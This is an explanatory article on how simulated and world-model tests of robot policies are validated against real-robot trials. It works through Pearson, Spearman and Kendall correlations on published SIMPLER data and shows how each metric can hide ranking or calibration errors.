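# Correlation, ranking and error metrics for validating simulated tests of robot policies

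## How a simulated test of a robot policy is checked against reality

A robot policy is a program, usually a trained neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. The direct way to test a policy is to run it on a physical robot many times and count the successes. Because this is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, research groups increasingly run their policies in a simulator, or in a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras would record. Developers of driving software do the same. The results are useful only to the extent that they match results on real hardware. Researchers usually report that agreement as a single number: a Pearson correlation, a Spearman rank correlation, or the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV).

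### Policies, episodes and success rates

At each step, a policy receives camera images, an instruction such as "pick coke can", and often readings of the robot's own position. It returns an action, typically a small movement of the arm and a command to the gripper. The robot carries out the action, the cameras record the new scene, and the cycle repeats several times a second. One complete attempt at a task is an episode, also called a trial or a rollout.

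A person or a piece of software must then decide whether the attempt succeeded. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated testing on physical robots, treats this decision as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to the state of the scene. Evaluating a policy then means estimating the probability that it scores 1. The criteria for success are partly a matter of convention. In the study's tests, a drawer counts as open once it has moved 1.5 cm, and a cloth counts as folded if the fold reaches a quarter of the way along the diagonal.

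The real success rate is the share of real episodes in which the policy completes the task. A policy that picks up a can in 64 of 75 episodes has a rate of 0.853. Operators move the objects to new starting positions between episodes, so the rate is an average over those positions. It is measured with one set of objects, one camera setup and one room, and may be different if any of these change.

### Why real trials are scarce

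A single attempt may take only a few minutes, but it occupies a robot and normally a person, who has to supervise the robot, reset the scene and score the result. Zhou and colleagues cite the evaluation of OpenVLA, an openly available policy for many tasks, which took more than 2,500 episodes on four robot setups at three institutions and over 100 hours of human labor. By contrast, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of language models can run each new checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) through standard benchmarks at little cost.

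Automating real trials helps to a limited extent. The AutoEval system uses one neural network to detect success and another to reset the scene, and a single robot station completed about 850 episodes in 24 hours with three human interventions. But after roughly eight hours, the inexpensive arm's motors overheated and the scores began to drift, so the group now pauses testing for 20 minutes every six hours. The system also covers only five tasks in three fixed scenes, while the number of conditions a policy may meet multiplies with every object position and camera angle. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that picks the most informative condition to test next. Over 2,331 real trials, it typically saved at least 20–40% of the effort of random testing, but that saving is small relative to the number of possible conditions.

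Some tests are too dangerous to run on hardware. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) looked for unsafe behavior in simulated scenes. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors inside. The researchers then reproduced these failures with real props. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that real road tests of cars give reliable feedback but are costly, risky and impossible to repeat exactly.

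### What simulators and world models offer

An evaluator is anything that scores policies in place of real trials. The older kind is the physics simulator. Its builders supply the shape, mass and friction of each object, and the software calculates how things move and draws the images that the policy receives. Simulated tests are repeatable and cause no physical damage, but they need a digital model of every object, handle cloth and liquids poorly, and produce images that differ from those of a real camera. Choromanski and colleagues note that closing this visual gap can take months of skilled work.

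A world model is a learned alternative to a hand-built simulator, often a video generator adapted to respond to robot actions. The test starts from a real photograph of the scene. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those images. This repeats until the episode ends. Nobody has to build the objects by hand. For example, Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind could add a new object to a scene by describing the change in words to an image editor.

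World models also have faults. In the DeepMind tests, which used eight-second episodes, objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. *WorldGym* (2025) reports a more systematic error. When the researchers added random noise to a policy's actions, their world model greatly overestimated the policy's success rate.

What a predicted success rate means depends on whether the policy responds to the generated images and on who judges success. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the world model generated each video from only the session's first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy never reacted to the world model's mistakes. That study used the language model GPT-5 to judge the generated videos, while Choromanski and colleagues used people. Errors in either the video or the judgment can make the predicted rate wrong.

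### Two tables and one number

A validation compares an evaluator's scores with reference outcomes for the same policies and tasks. For K policies and T tasks, the real trials give a K × T table whose entry R(k, t) is the real success rate of policy k on task t. The evaluator produces a second table of the same shape, containing predicted success rates P(k, t). The reliability of each entry depends on the number of episodes used to estimate it.

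In *ViTacWorld* (2026), for example, researchers tested three checkpoints of one policy on four tasks, both in reality and in a world model that predicts touch as well as vision. For each of the 12 combinations of checkpoint and task, they compared 50 real episodes with 50 imagined ones, which gave 600 pairs in total. A human annotator applied the same success criteria to both episodes in each pair.

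A metric reduces the pair of tables, which hold 24 rates in this example, to one number, so quite different patterns of error can produce the same result. The researcher also has to choose whether to compute the metric for each task and average the results, or to pool all K × T pairs of rates. These two methods can give different values for the same tables.

In the protocol of Ma and colleagues, researchers first collect real episodes from several policy checkpoints and have people label the outcomes. They then train the world model only on other episodes, because a model trained on a test recording might reproduce its memorized ending. Finally, they run each policy inside the world model, starting from the first frame of a held-out episode, and compare the simulated outcomes with the labeled real ones.

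The reference results sometimes come from another simulator instead of from reality. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 240 action sequences from four policies through their world model and compared the outcomes with those in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0. Cao and colleagues compared their scores for 83 driving planners with scores from the nuPlan simulator. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) uses a benchmark that runs on the driving simulator CARLA as its reference. WorldGym's developers ran one test against the LIBERO simulator and another with videos of real robots.

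With a simulated reference, researchers can run as many reference episodes as they like under identical conditions. But high agreement then means only that one program reproduces the results of another. It doesn't measure how closely the reference simulator matches the physical world, so a reader who finds a correlation in an abstract needs to know whether the reference was simulated or physical.

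### The SIMPLER experiment

Much current practice goes back to *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* by Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), which introduced the SIMPLER set of simulated test environments and the metric MMRV (mean maximum rank violation). Li and colleagues aim for relative agreement, meaning that a policy that does better than another on the robot should also do better in simulation. They write that "a simulator will always be an imperfect proxy for the real world", and they do not try to reproduce a policy's real behavior one to one. Developers could use relative agreement as an inexpensive guide while they improve a policy, then follow up with real trials.

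The experiment used two robots: the Google Robot, from Google's RT series of research projects, and the WidowX, a small and inexpensive arm. On the Google Robot, the group compared six policies. Three were checkpoints of one policy, RT-1, taken after 1,120, 58,240 and 400,120 training steps, according to the project's code page, *SimplerEnv*. The paper calls them "Begin", "15%" and "Converged". The other three were RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base, which learned from data pooled from many kinds of robot. On the WidowX, the group compared RT-1-X, Octo-Base and a smaller version, Octo-Small.

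The protocol for the real trials was as follows.

| Robot | Task | Real trials per policy | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Robot | Pick up a Coke can | 75 | 3 can orientations, 25 positions |
| Google Robot | Move one object near another | 60 | 5 sets of objects, 2 layouts, 6 assignments of roles |
| Google Robot | Open or close a drawer | 54 | 9 robot positions, 3 drawers, 2 actions |
| Google Robot | Open the top drawer and put an apple in | 27 | 3 robot positions, 9 apple positions |
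| WidowX | Put a spoon on a towel | 24 | 12 placements, 2 orientations |
| WidowX | Put a carrot on a plate | 24 | 12 placements, 2 orientations |
| WidowX | Stack one block on another | 24 | 12 placements, 2 spacings |
| WidowX | Put an eggplant in a basket | 24 | Random position and orientation |

The last row is slightly doubtful because the published real rates for the eggplant task, such as 0.233 and 0.433, are possible with 30 trials but not with 24.

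A policy trained on real camera images may fail in a simulator only because the colors look wrong, so Li and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, Visual Matching, makes the simulated scene resemble the real one. They placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects, projected photographed textures onto the objects, and recolored the arm. Because the real arm changes color somewhat as it moves, they ran the Google Robot tests with four versions of the arm and averaged the results. The second, Variant Aggregation, instead averages results over scenes with different backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table textures. Visual Matching agreed better with the real trials on average, and they recommend it as the default.

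They treated the physics more roughly. They tuned the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until recorded commands produced motions close to the recorded ones, but for most objects they looked up a typical density for the material and assumed it was the same throughout the object. On a consumer graphics card, one of the simulated environments runs about seven times as fast as a real trial.

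These are the results for picking up the Coke can with matched scenes, from the highest real rate to the lowest:

| Policy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15% of training) | 0.920 | 0.710 |
| RT-2-X | 0.907 | 0.787 |
| RT-1 (converged) | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| RT-1-X | 0.760 | 0.567 |
| Octo-Base | 0.293 | 0.170 |
| RT-1 (start of training) | 0.133 | 0.027 |

In the terms used above, this is one column from each of the two tables, with K = 6. Each real rate comes from 75 episodes, so the best policy succeeded 69 times and the worst 10 times. Each predicted rate comes from 300 simulated episodes, except for Octo-Base, which has 900 because its output is partly random and the group ran it with three random seeds. The simulation clearly separates the two weak policies from the four stronger ones, but it reverses the order of the best three.

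Results like these may not hold for policies outside the table. Zhou and colleagues tested SIMPLER on six policies, some of them new, and found that its accuracy varied by policy. In simulation, Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink, but it often succeeded on the real robot.

### Three questions for an evaluator

A developer choosing between two checkpoints wants to know which policy is better. For that purpose, the predicted success rates can all be too low, as long as they put the policies in the right order. SIMPLER was designed for this use.

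A buyer who has already chosen a policy wants to know how good it is, and can't learn this from a ranking. Based on the simulated result alone, a buyer would expect RT-1 at 15% of training to fail with the can about three times in ten, but on the real robot it failed less than once in ten.

A success rate is not enough to decide whether a robot is safe enough to work near people, because it measures neither what the failures look like nor how often the worst of them happen. During SIMPLER's real drawer trials, the operators stopped testing the earliest RT-1 checkpoint after two attempts because they judged that it might damage the robot. The published table gives its real success rate as 0.000, which is also what a policy that never moved the arm would score.

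## Pearson correlation and what it hides

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely predicted and real success rates follow a straight line. It is 1 if the points for the policies lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Since any rising line gives an r of 1, r can be 1 even when every prediction is far too low.

### Calculating r for the Coke can task

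For one task, write Rₖ and Pₖ for policy k's real and predicted rates, and R̄ and P̄ for their averages over the policies. Then

r = Σ (Rₖ − R̄)(Pₖ − P̄) / √[ Σ (Rₖ − R̄)² × Σ (Pₖ − P̄)² ]

A policy adds a positive amount to the numerator if it scores above average in both tests or below average in both. The denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

For SIMPLER's Coke can task, the average real rate is 0.644 and the average predicted rate is 0.519. The deviations from these averages are as follows.

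| Policy | Real rate minus average | Predicted rate minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15% of training) | +0.276 | +0.191 | 0.053 |
| RT-2-X | +0.262 | +0.267 | 0.070 |
| RT-1 (converged) | +0.209 | +0.337 | 0.070 |
| RT-1-X | +0.116 | +0.047 | 0.005 |
| Octo-Base | −0.351 | −0.349 | 0.123 |
| RT-1 (start of training) | −0.511 | −0.493 | 0.252 |

The products sum to 0.573. The squared deviations sum to 0.586 for the real rates and 0.589 for the predicted ones, so r is 0.573 / √(0.586 × 0.589). With unrounded rates, r is 0.976, the value Li and colleagues report. The two weakest policies account for about two-thirds of the numerator.

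### Why a high r does not mean accurate success rates

Pearson's r does not change if a fault in the simulator turns every predicted rate P into a + bP, where b is positive. The average changes in the same way, so a disappears when we subtract the average, and every deviation is multiplied by b. This factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. If the simulator halved all six Coke can scores, r would still be 0.976.

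Something close to this happened when Li and colleagues repeated the Coke can test in a different physics simulator, Isaac Sim, with five of the six policies. They obtained an r of 0.973, even though every policy succeeded at most half as often in simulation as in real trials. The best policy succeeded in 92% of real trials but only 44% of simulated ones.

SIMPLER's block-stacking task is a more extreme case. Two of the three policies never stacked the blocks, either on the robot or in simulation. The third, Octo-Small, succeeded in 12.5% of real trials and 4.2% of simulated ones. Its simulated success rate is about a third of the real one, yet r is 1.000. Any simulated rate above zero for Octo-Small, even 100%, would give the same r, because the two failing policies share one point on the graph, and a straight line always passes through two distinct points.

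For the same reason, r changes little when an error in the physics affects all the policies in similar ways. Li and colleagues tried four masses for the can, from 10 to 80 grams, with four levels of gripper friction. These changes moved the policies' success rates by up to 15%, while r stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. They take this as evidence that SIMPLER works without precise physical measurements. That is reasonable for ranking policies, but it also means that a wrong mass or friction is hard to detect from r.

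Simulated scores that have a high Pearson correlation with real scores may still need to be shifted and rescaled before the two agree, and fitting that adjustment requires real results. Published descriptions sometimes overstate what the metric measures. For example, *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for generating simulated scenes, states that Pearson correlation "captures score-level agreement".

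Reporting the fitted line alongside r supplies much of the information that r leaves out. *ProWorld* (2026) reports an r of 0.95 for a world model tested on 12 combinations of policy and task. The fitted line, in percentages, is predicted rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.53. On this line, a policy that never succeeds on the robot scores about 11% in the world model, and one that always succeeds scores about 93%. Before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data, the line was 0.76 × real rate + 18.41, so a policy that always failed would have scored about 18%. The newer line is substantially better for spotting bad policies, but r rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. Papers can also report the average error directly, as *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) does for simulated tests of a surgical robot.

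### How the choice of policies changes r

If we remove Octo-Base and the earliest RT-1 checkpoint from the Coke can table, r falls from 0.976 to about 0.62, even though the simulator's scores for the other four policies are unchanged. If we also remove RT-1-X, leaving the best three, r falls below −0.9 because the simulator ranks those three in reverse order. Their real success rates are close (69, 68 and 64 successes out of 75), so the reversal may well be due to chance. But the high r for all six policies is almost no evidence that the simulator can separate the best three.

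An evaluator can achieve a high r with little information. One that only sorted policies into "strong" and "weak", giving 0.73 to each of the four better policies and 0.10 to each of the other two, would have an r of 0.975 on this task. That is practically the same as SIMPLER's, although this evaluator couldn't distinguish between any two policies in the same group.

The general relationship is simple if we assume that the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the real rates. Let s be the standard deviation of the policies' real success rates (a measure of how spread out they are) and e the standard deviation of the errors. Then, for a large set of policies,

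r = s / √(s² + e²)

Take an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.10:

| Spread of real success rates (s) | Typical error (e) | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The errors are equally large in all three rows. A research group can therefore easily obtain a high r by including a policy that barely works, such as a checkpoint from the start of training. Including one is legitimate as a check, since an evaluator that gave it a high score would be useless. But developers mainly need a simulator to help them choose between several good policies, because they can usually tell without one that an almost untrained policy is bad. The relevant r for that choice is the one calculated over policies of similar quality.

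Li and colleagues point out that when policies perform similarly on the robot, small differences that are often noise can change r drastically. This was one of their two reasons for introducing MMRV. A low r is therefore not conclusive evidence against an evaluator, because the policies in the test may have been too alike. A later section covers the separate problem of how uncertain r is with only a handful of policies and trials.

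### Correct order along a curve

Their other reason was that r penalizes an evaluator whose scores, plotted against real success rates, follow a curve instead of a straight line, even if it orders every policy correctly. Suppose five policies have real success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a simulator that makes the task too hard gives them 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.90. The simulator ranks the policies perfectly, but r is only 0.76. SIMPLER's Coke can scores have a much higher r despite reversing the order of the best three policies.

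Curves like this are likely when a simulated task is much harder or easier than the real one, because success rates can't go below 0 or above 1 and the scores bunch together near the limit. The low r would be misleading for a developer who only wants the best policy. The curve is a problem for a buyer who wants to know a policy's success rate, but it can be corrected with enough real results.

Bunched scores can also weaken the correlation. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose robot policies on the LIBERO simulator. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95%, while their results on the real robot ranged from poor to good, and the correlation between the two was poor. The narrow range would not by itself lower r, since r ignores scale. But when scores differ by only a few points, small errors are enough to obscure the real differences between policies.

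### Pooled and within-task correlation

So far, each r has been calculated across policies on a single task. A within-task correlation is the average of these values over several tasks. A pooled correlation is a single r calculated over every combination of policy and task, so it also reflects differences in difficulty between tasks, which can be much larger than the differences between policies.

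In an invented example, two evaluators score three policies, A, B and C, on three tasks. The first gives every policy the same score within each task. The second reverses the order of the policies on every task.

| Task | Real rates (A, B, C) | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Medium | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 |
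| Hard | 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 |
| **Pooled r** | | **0.99** | **0.97** |
| **Within-task r** | | **undefined** | **−1** |

The first evaluator gives no information about which policy is better, and its within-task r is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Anyone who relied on the second would choose the worst policy every time. Both have a very high pooled r only because they reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

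If a simulator makes one task too easy and another too hard, the pooled r may also be low even though the policies are in the right order on each task.

How much this matters depends on the data. For SIMPLER's four Google Robot tasks, with six policies each, the average within-task r is 0.93 and the pooled r over all 24 task-policy combinations is 0.94. The two are close because SIMPLER's policies differ so much. Differences between policies on the same task account for about 65% of the variation in the real rates, compared with under 2% in the invented example.

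A single r can also cover all the tasks without counting differences in their difficulty. This involves subtracting each task's average real rate from its real rates, and its average predicted rate from its predicted rates, before calculating r. For SIMPLER, the result is 0.91. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) similarly subtracts the average for each training budget before calculating rank correlation, because policies with larger budgets tend to have both lower prediction error and higher success. This tests whether the error predicts which of several training runs on the same budget turned out better.

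Papers differ on whether to pool tasks when calculating r. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that learn partly from human demonstrations, calculates r over 16 combinations of method and task, and argues that combining tasks gives a more reliable estimate. Sixteen points do give a steadier figure than four, but pooling changes what r measures, because the result partly reflects whether the tasks that are hard in the simulator are also hard in reality. ProWorld's 0.95 is also a pooled value, and the 0.91 in *WorldComposer* (2026) appears to be one too, since its graph combines four policies at several levels of difficulty.

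Other projects separate the tasks. *Physical Canvas* (2026), which tests a world model that predicts touch as well as vision, reports that the average within-task r rose from 0.602 to 0.885 after the researchers changed how they trained the model. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports picking, opening and closing separately, with an r of 0.96 for picking. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), which collects validations from eleven papers, lists SIMPLER, SimFoundry and PolaRiS among those whose reported correlations each cover a single task.

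### What the PolaRiS figures measure

PolaRiS, which builds a simulated copy of a real scene from a short video, reports two correlations that are easy to confuse. The better known is an average within-task r of 0.83. Jain and colleagues set up six real scenes, each with its own task, and copied them in simulation. They ran five policies 20 times each in every real scene and 50 times each in every copy, calculated r for each scene, and averaged the results. Because r is calculated separately for each scene, differences in difficulty between tasks can't inflate the average. The scores include partial credit for steps such as reaching an object or lifting it, so they are not simple success rates.

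The average r of 0.83 comes from the version published at a robotics conference in 2026, whereas the 2025 preprint gave 0.9. In both versions the worst scene has an r of 0.81, which is surprisingly close to the newer average. A likely reason is that the later version randomly resamples the episodes to estimate uncertainty, which adds noise and tends to lower r. The researchers calculated the 0.81 without resampling.

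The other figure, 0.98, compares PolaRiS with RoboArena, a benchmark in which several institutions test policies on real robots. Each policy has one average score from each source, so task difficulty again plays no direct role. The graph has one point per policy, but only four points in total because RoboArena had no results for the fifth policy. The two averages also cover different tasks. Jain and colleagues caution that their simulated scenes represent only a small part of what RoboArena tests and leave out soft objects and complicated contact.

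Both figures compare the original policies in real tests with retrained versions in simulation. Before the simulated tests, the researchers trained every policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations so that it would cope with the simulated images. Without this extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. Someone who uses the simulator without the retraining should therefore not expect to match the 0.83.

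Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that there is "lots of room for improvement" in matching absolute performance. When they randomly varied friction, object mass and the robot's controller settings, all the policies did worse in simulation, but r stayed at 0.76 or higher.

### A coefficient raised by tuning the simulator

The use of r to judge robot simulators goes back at least to *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), which Li and colleagues cite as their precedent. In that study, a small wheeled robot had to reach a given point in a room with cardboard obstacles. The researchers scanned the room, loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation models in both the real room and the simulated copy, with 45 real episodes per model. Their measure, the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), is Pearson's r with one point per model.

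With essentially the settings of a 2019 competition held in the Habitat simulator, r between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. For a second score, which gives more credit for shorter routes, r was 0.603.

Much of the trouble came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as a character does in many video games. The models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, but the real robot stops when it touches something. Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest r, testing eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements with sliding on and with it off. The best combination was no sliding and no movement error.

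| Score | r with competition settings | r after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Success weighted by route length | 0.603 | 0.875 |

On the route-length score, the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five, out of 36.

The improved coefficients come from the same nine models and the same real trials that the researchers used to choose the settings. The researchers describe needing no new real trials for the search as an advantage. But reusing the same trials also means that 0.844 is the best of 22 attempts to fit one set of results, and some of those attempts could have scored well by luck. It measures how well the simulator can be made to fit these nine models, and probably overstates how well it would predict the results of a tenth.

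The simulator probably did improve. The search covered only two settings, and turning off sliding makes sense regardless of its effect on r, since real robots don't slide along walls. The gain also doesn't depend on any single model. If we remove each of the nine models in turn and recalculate r from the published route-length scores, it stays between 0.83 and 0.91 with the tuned settings, compared with 0.47 to 0.79 with the original ones.

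The choice of zero movement error is less convincing, because real robots never move perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error, taken from earlier measurements, may not match the conditions in their room. Zero error may also have suited these nine models by chance.

A proper test would require fixing both settings before running new models, preferably in a different room. At about six minutes per episode, 45 episodes would take four and a half hours of robot time for each new model.

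## Spearman and Kendall rank correlation and what they hide

Rank correlation measures whether an evaluator puts policies in the right order, regardless of the scores themselves. Unlike Pearson correlation, it doesn't penalize a curved relationship, as long as the curve always rises. The two usual coefficients are Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ. Neither depends on how far apart the policies' scores are, so some serious errors look the same as trivial ones.

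### Spearman correlation on the Coke can task

To calculate ρ, we rank the policies by real success rate, rank them again by predicted success rate, and take the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / [K(K² − 1)]

where K is the number of policies and dₖ is the difference between policy k's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

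For SIMPLER's Coke can task, the ranks are as follows.

| Policy | Real rank | Predicted rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15% of training) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| RT-2-X | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| RT-1 (converged) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| RT-1-X | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| RT-1 (start of training) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The best and third-best policies have swapped places. The squared differences sum to 8, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. Pearson's r for the same data is 0.976.

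Tied policies share the average of the ranks they occupy, so two policies tied for second place each get 2.5. The short formula is not exact when there are ties, and it can be badly wrong. If a simulator gave all six policies the same score, each would get a predicted rank of 3.5, and the short formula would give a ρ of 0.5 even though the scores don't distinguish between the policies. The full calculation correctly leaves ρ undefined. Ties are common in robot data because several policies may fail every episode of a hard task.

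### Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of policy pairs that the evaluator puts in the right order, and Kendall's τ is that share minus the share in the wrong order. On the Coke can task, SIMPLER ranks six policies, which form 15 pairs. It misorders the three pairs among the best three policies and gets the other 12 right, so its pairwise accuracy is 80% and its τ is 12/15 − 3/15 = 0.60.

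Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two contain the same information. Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret because it is the chance that the evaluator picks the better of two policies drawn at random from the table. Guessing would give 50%, which corresponds to a τ of 0.

Ties again need a rule, and the choice of rule can change which evaluator looks better. The previous section described an evaluator that only sorts the six policies into "strong" and "weak". Its ρ is 0.83 with tied ranks averaged, and its τ is 0.73 in the common tie-adjusted version, tau-b. Both are higher than SIMPLER's. But this evaluator leaves seven of the 15 pairs tied. If ties count as errors, its pairwise accuracy is 53%, well below SIMPLER's 80%.

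### Why the coefficients differ on the same data

All three coefficients can be written as sums over pairs of policies. They differ in how much weight each pair gets.

| Coefficient | Weight of each pair | Share of total weight on the three wrong pairs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | Equal | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.60 |
| Spearman's ρ | Number of places apart in the real ranking | 4 of 35 (11%) | 0.77 |
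| Pearson's r | Real gap × predicted gap | About 0.4% | 0.976 |

Each rank coefficient equals 1 minus twice the share in the third column. Spearman's ρ is higher than Kendall's τ because the misordered policies are only one or two places apart, and ρ gives such pairs less weight than a pair at opposite ends of the list.

The reversal barely affects Pearson's r because the best three policies' real success rates are within 7 percentage points of each other, while all six span 79 points. Converting the rates to ranks turns that small difference into two of the five steps between first and last place.

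### What ranks leave out

Suppose policies A, B, C and D have real success rates of 0.95, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.04. Three simulators each rank them correctly except for swapping one pair of neighbors.

| Simulated order | Real gap between the swapped policies | ρ | τ | Real success rate of the simulator's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
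| A, B, D, C | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Swapping B and C matters little because their success rates differ by one point. Swapping C and D is a much larger error, but it lowers each coefficient by exactly the same amount as swapping B and C.

Both coefficients also give an error the same weight wherever it occurs in the list. A developer who deployed the first simulator's top choice would get a policy that fails half the time instead of one that nearly always works. With the third simulator, an equally large error at the bottom of the list would not affect the choice.

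### Testing SIMPLER's objection to Spearman

Li and colleagues decided against Spearman because it ignores how far apart the policies' real-world results are. They give the example of two hypothetical simulators that each misorder one pair of policies. The pair misordered by the first simulator performs almost equally on the real robot, so the error may be measurement noise, while the pair misordered by the second is far apart. Spearman gives both simulators the same score, although the first is clearly more useful.

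Their published results contain a real example. These are three of the Google Robot tasks, with the same six policies and matched scenes:

| Task | Policies in the wrong order | Largest real gap between them | r | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a Coke can | 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 0.067 | 0.976 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Open or close a drawer | 2nd and 3rd | 0.167 | 0.915 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Move one object near another | 5th and 6th | 0.333 | 0.855 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

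The drawer and move-near tasks have identical rank coefficients, but the two policies misranked in the move-near task have real success rates twice as far apart. On the real robot, Octo-Base succeeded in 21 of 60 move-near trials and the earliest RT-1 checkpoint in 1. Their simulated success rates were 4.2% and 5.0%. The Coke can task has by far the smallest errors but the lowest ρ. If the best policy had succeeded in two fewer of its 75 real trials, ρ would have risen from 0.77 to 0.83, while r would have changed by less than 0.01.

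So the objection holds on their own data. But a developer also cares whether the simulator picks the best policy. In the move-near task it does, and its large error involves two policies that nobody would choose. In the Coke can task, it picks the third-best policy, whose real success is about 7 points below the best policy's. Spearman is higher for the move-near task, where the simulator makes the better choice, but only by luck, since it doesn't give extra weight to errors at the top of the ranking.

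Spearman is still the better coefficient when the relationship is curved. In the earlier example of a simulator that makes a task too hard, r was only 0.76, but ρ and τ are both 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. Their own metric, covered in the next section, also measures order but weights ranking errors by their size.

### Pooled ranks in H2RBench

*H2RBench* compares four methods for training robots on videos of people combined with a limited number of robot demonstrations. It reports a Spearman's ρ of 0.851 between simulated and real success rates over 16 combinations of method and task. For policies trained without the human videos, ρ is 0.940. It pools the tasks because each has only four methods, so swapping two methods with adjacent ranks would lower a single task's ρ from 1 to 0.8.

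But a pooled ρ, like a pooled r, partly reflects differences in task difficulty. The 16 method-task combinations form 120 pairs, of which only 24 compare two methods on the same task. In simulation, every method put a mug on a plate in at least 56% of trials, and none fitted a donut onto a peg in more than 35%. In the previous section's invented example, the evaluator that reversed the order of the policies on every task still has a pooled ρ of 0.80. The pooled 0.851 is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark ranks methods correctly within a task.

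For each method and task, the researchers trained one policy on simulated robot demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another on real robot demonstrations and tested it on the robot. The coefficient therefore measures whether a ranking of training methods carries over to real hardware, not whether the simulator can rank finished policies.

One method, AMPLIFY, accounts for much of the disagreement, and leaving it out raises ρ to 0.902. The researchers suggest that AMPLIFY learns less well from the uneven movements of a human-controlled robot than from the smooth movements a planning program generates in simulation. If so, the disagreement comes from the training data, not from the simulator's physics or images.

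### Counting correct choices between two policies

With only two policies, ρ and τ can only be 1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so it makes more sense to count how often the simulated and real rankings agree over many comparisons. Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) did this in *YUBI-Real2Sim* for two-armed robots with a fisheye camera on each wrist. They reconstructed three real scenes from video and tested two policies on each of three tasks in every scene, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. They excluded comparisons in which the real success rates tied, and counted a tie in simulation as an error.

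The simulator ranked the policies in the same order as the real trials in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was a cup-moving task, where the policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials but 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. The real rates differ by one success in 20 trials, so it isn't clear which policy is better. The simulated 36-point gap in favor of the second policy is a much clearer failure, but pairwise accuracy counts it the same as any other ranking error.

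Correct choices can be just as fragile. In one of the eight correct choices, the two policies completed 15 and 14 of their 80 simulated trials, so the result could have reversed if two trials had ended differently. When Nishizawa and colleagues cut a hole in the reconstructed ceiling, the same two policies completed one and nine trials, which put them in the wrong order. Removing a random 30% of the video frames used to train the reconstruction reduced the number of correct choices from eight to six.

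The predicted success rates were also off by an average of 31 percentage points. The group says that matching these rates is not a goal. A user could reasonably treat the benchmark as a rough guide to which of two policies to try first, but not to how often either would succeed.

### A correlation explained by the amount of training data

A rank correlation can also be high because both measures depend on a third variable. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* examines a common test that needs no simulator, which measures how far a policy's actions differ from a human's in demonstrations kept out of training. The study compared this error with the results of 930 real trials in which a low-cost arm had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The 82 checkpoints tested came from models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations.

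Lower error should go with higher success, so a useful measure would have a ρ close to −1.

| Model | ρ over all checkpoints | ρ expected from the amount of data alone | ρ within training budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
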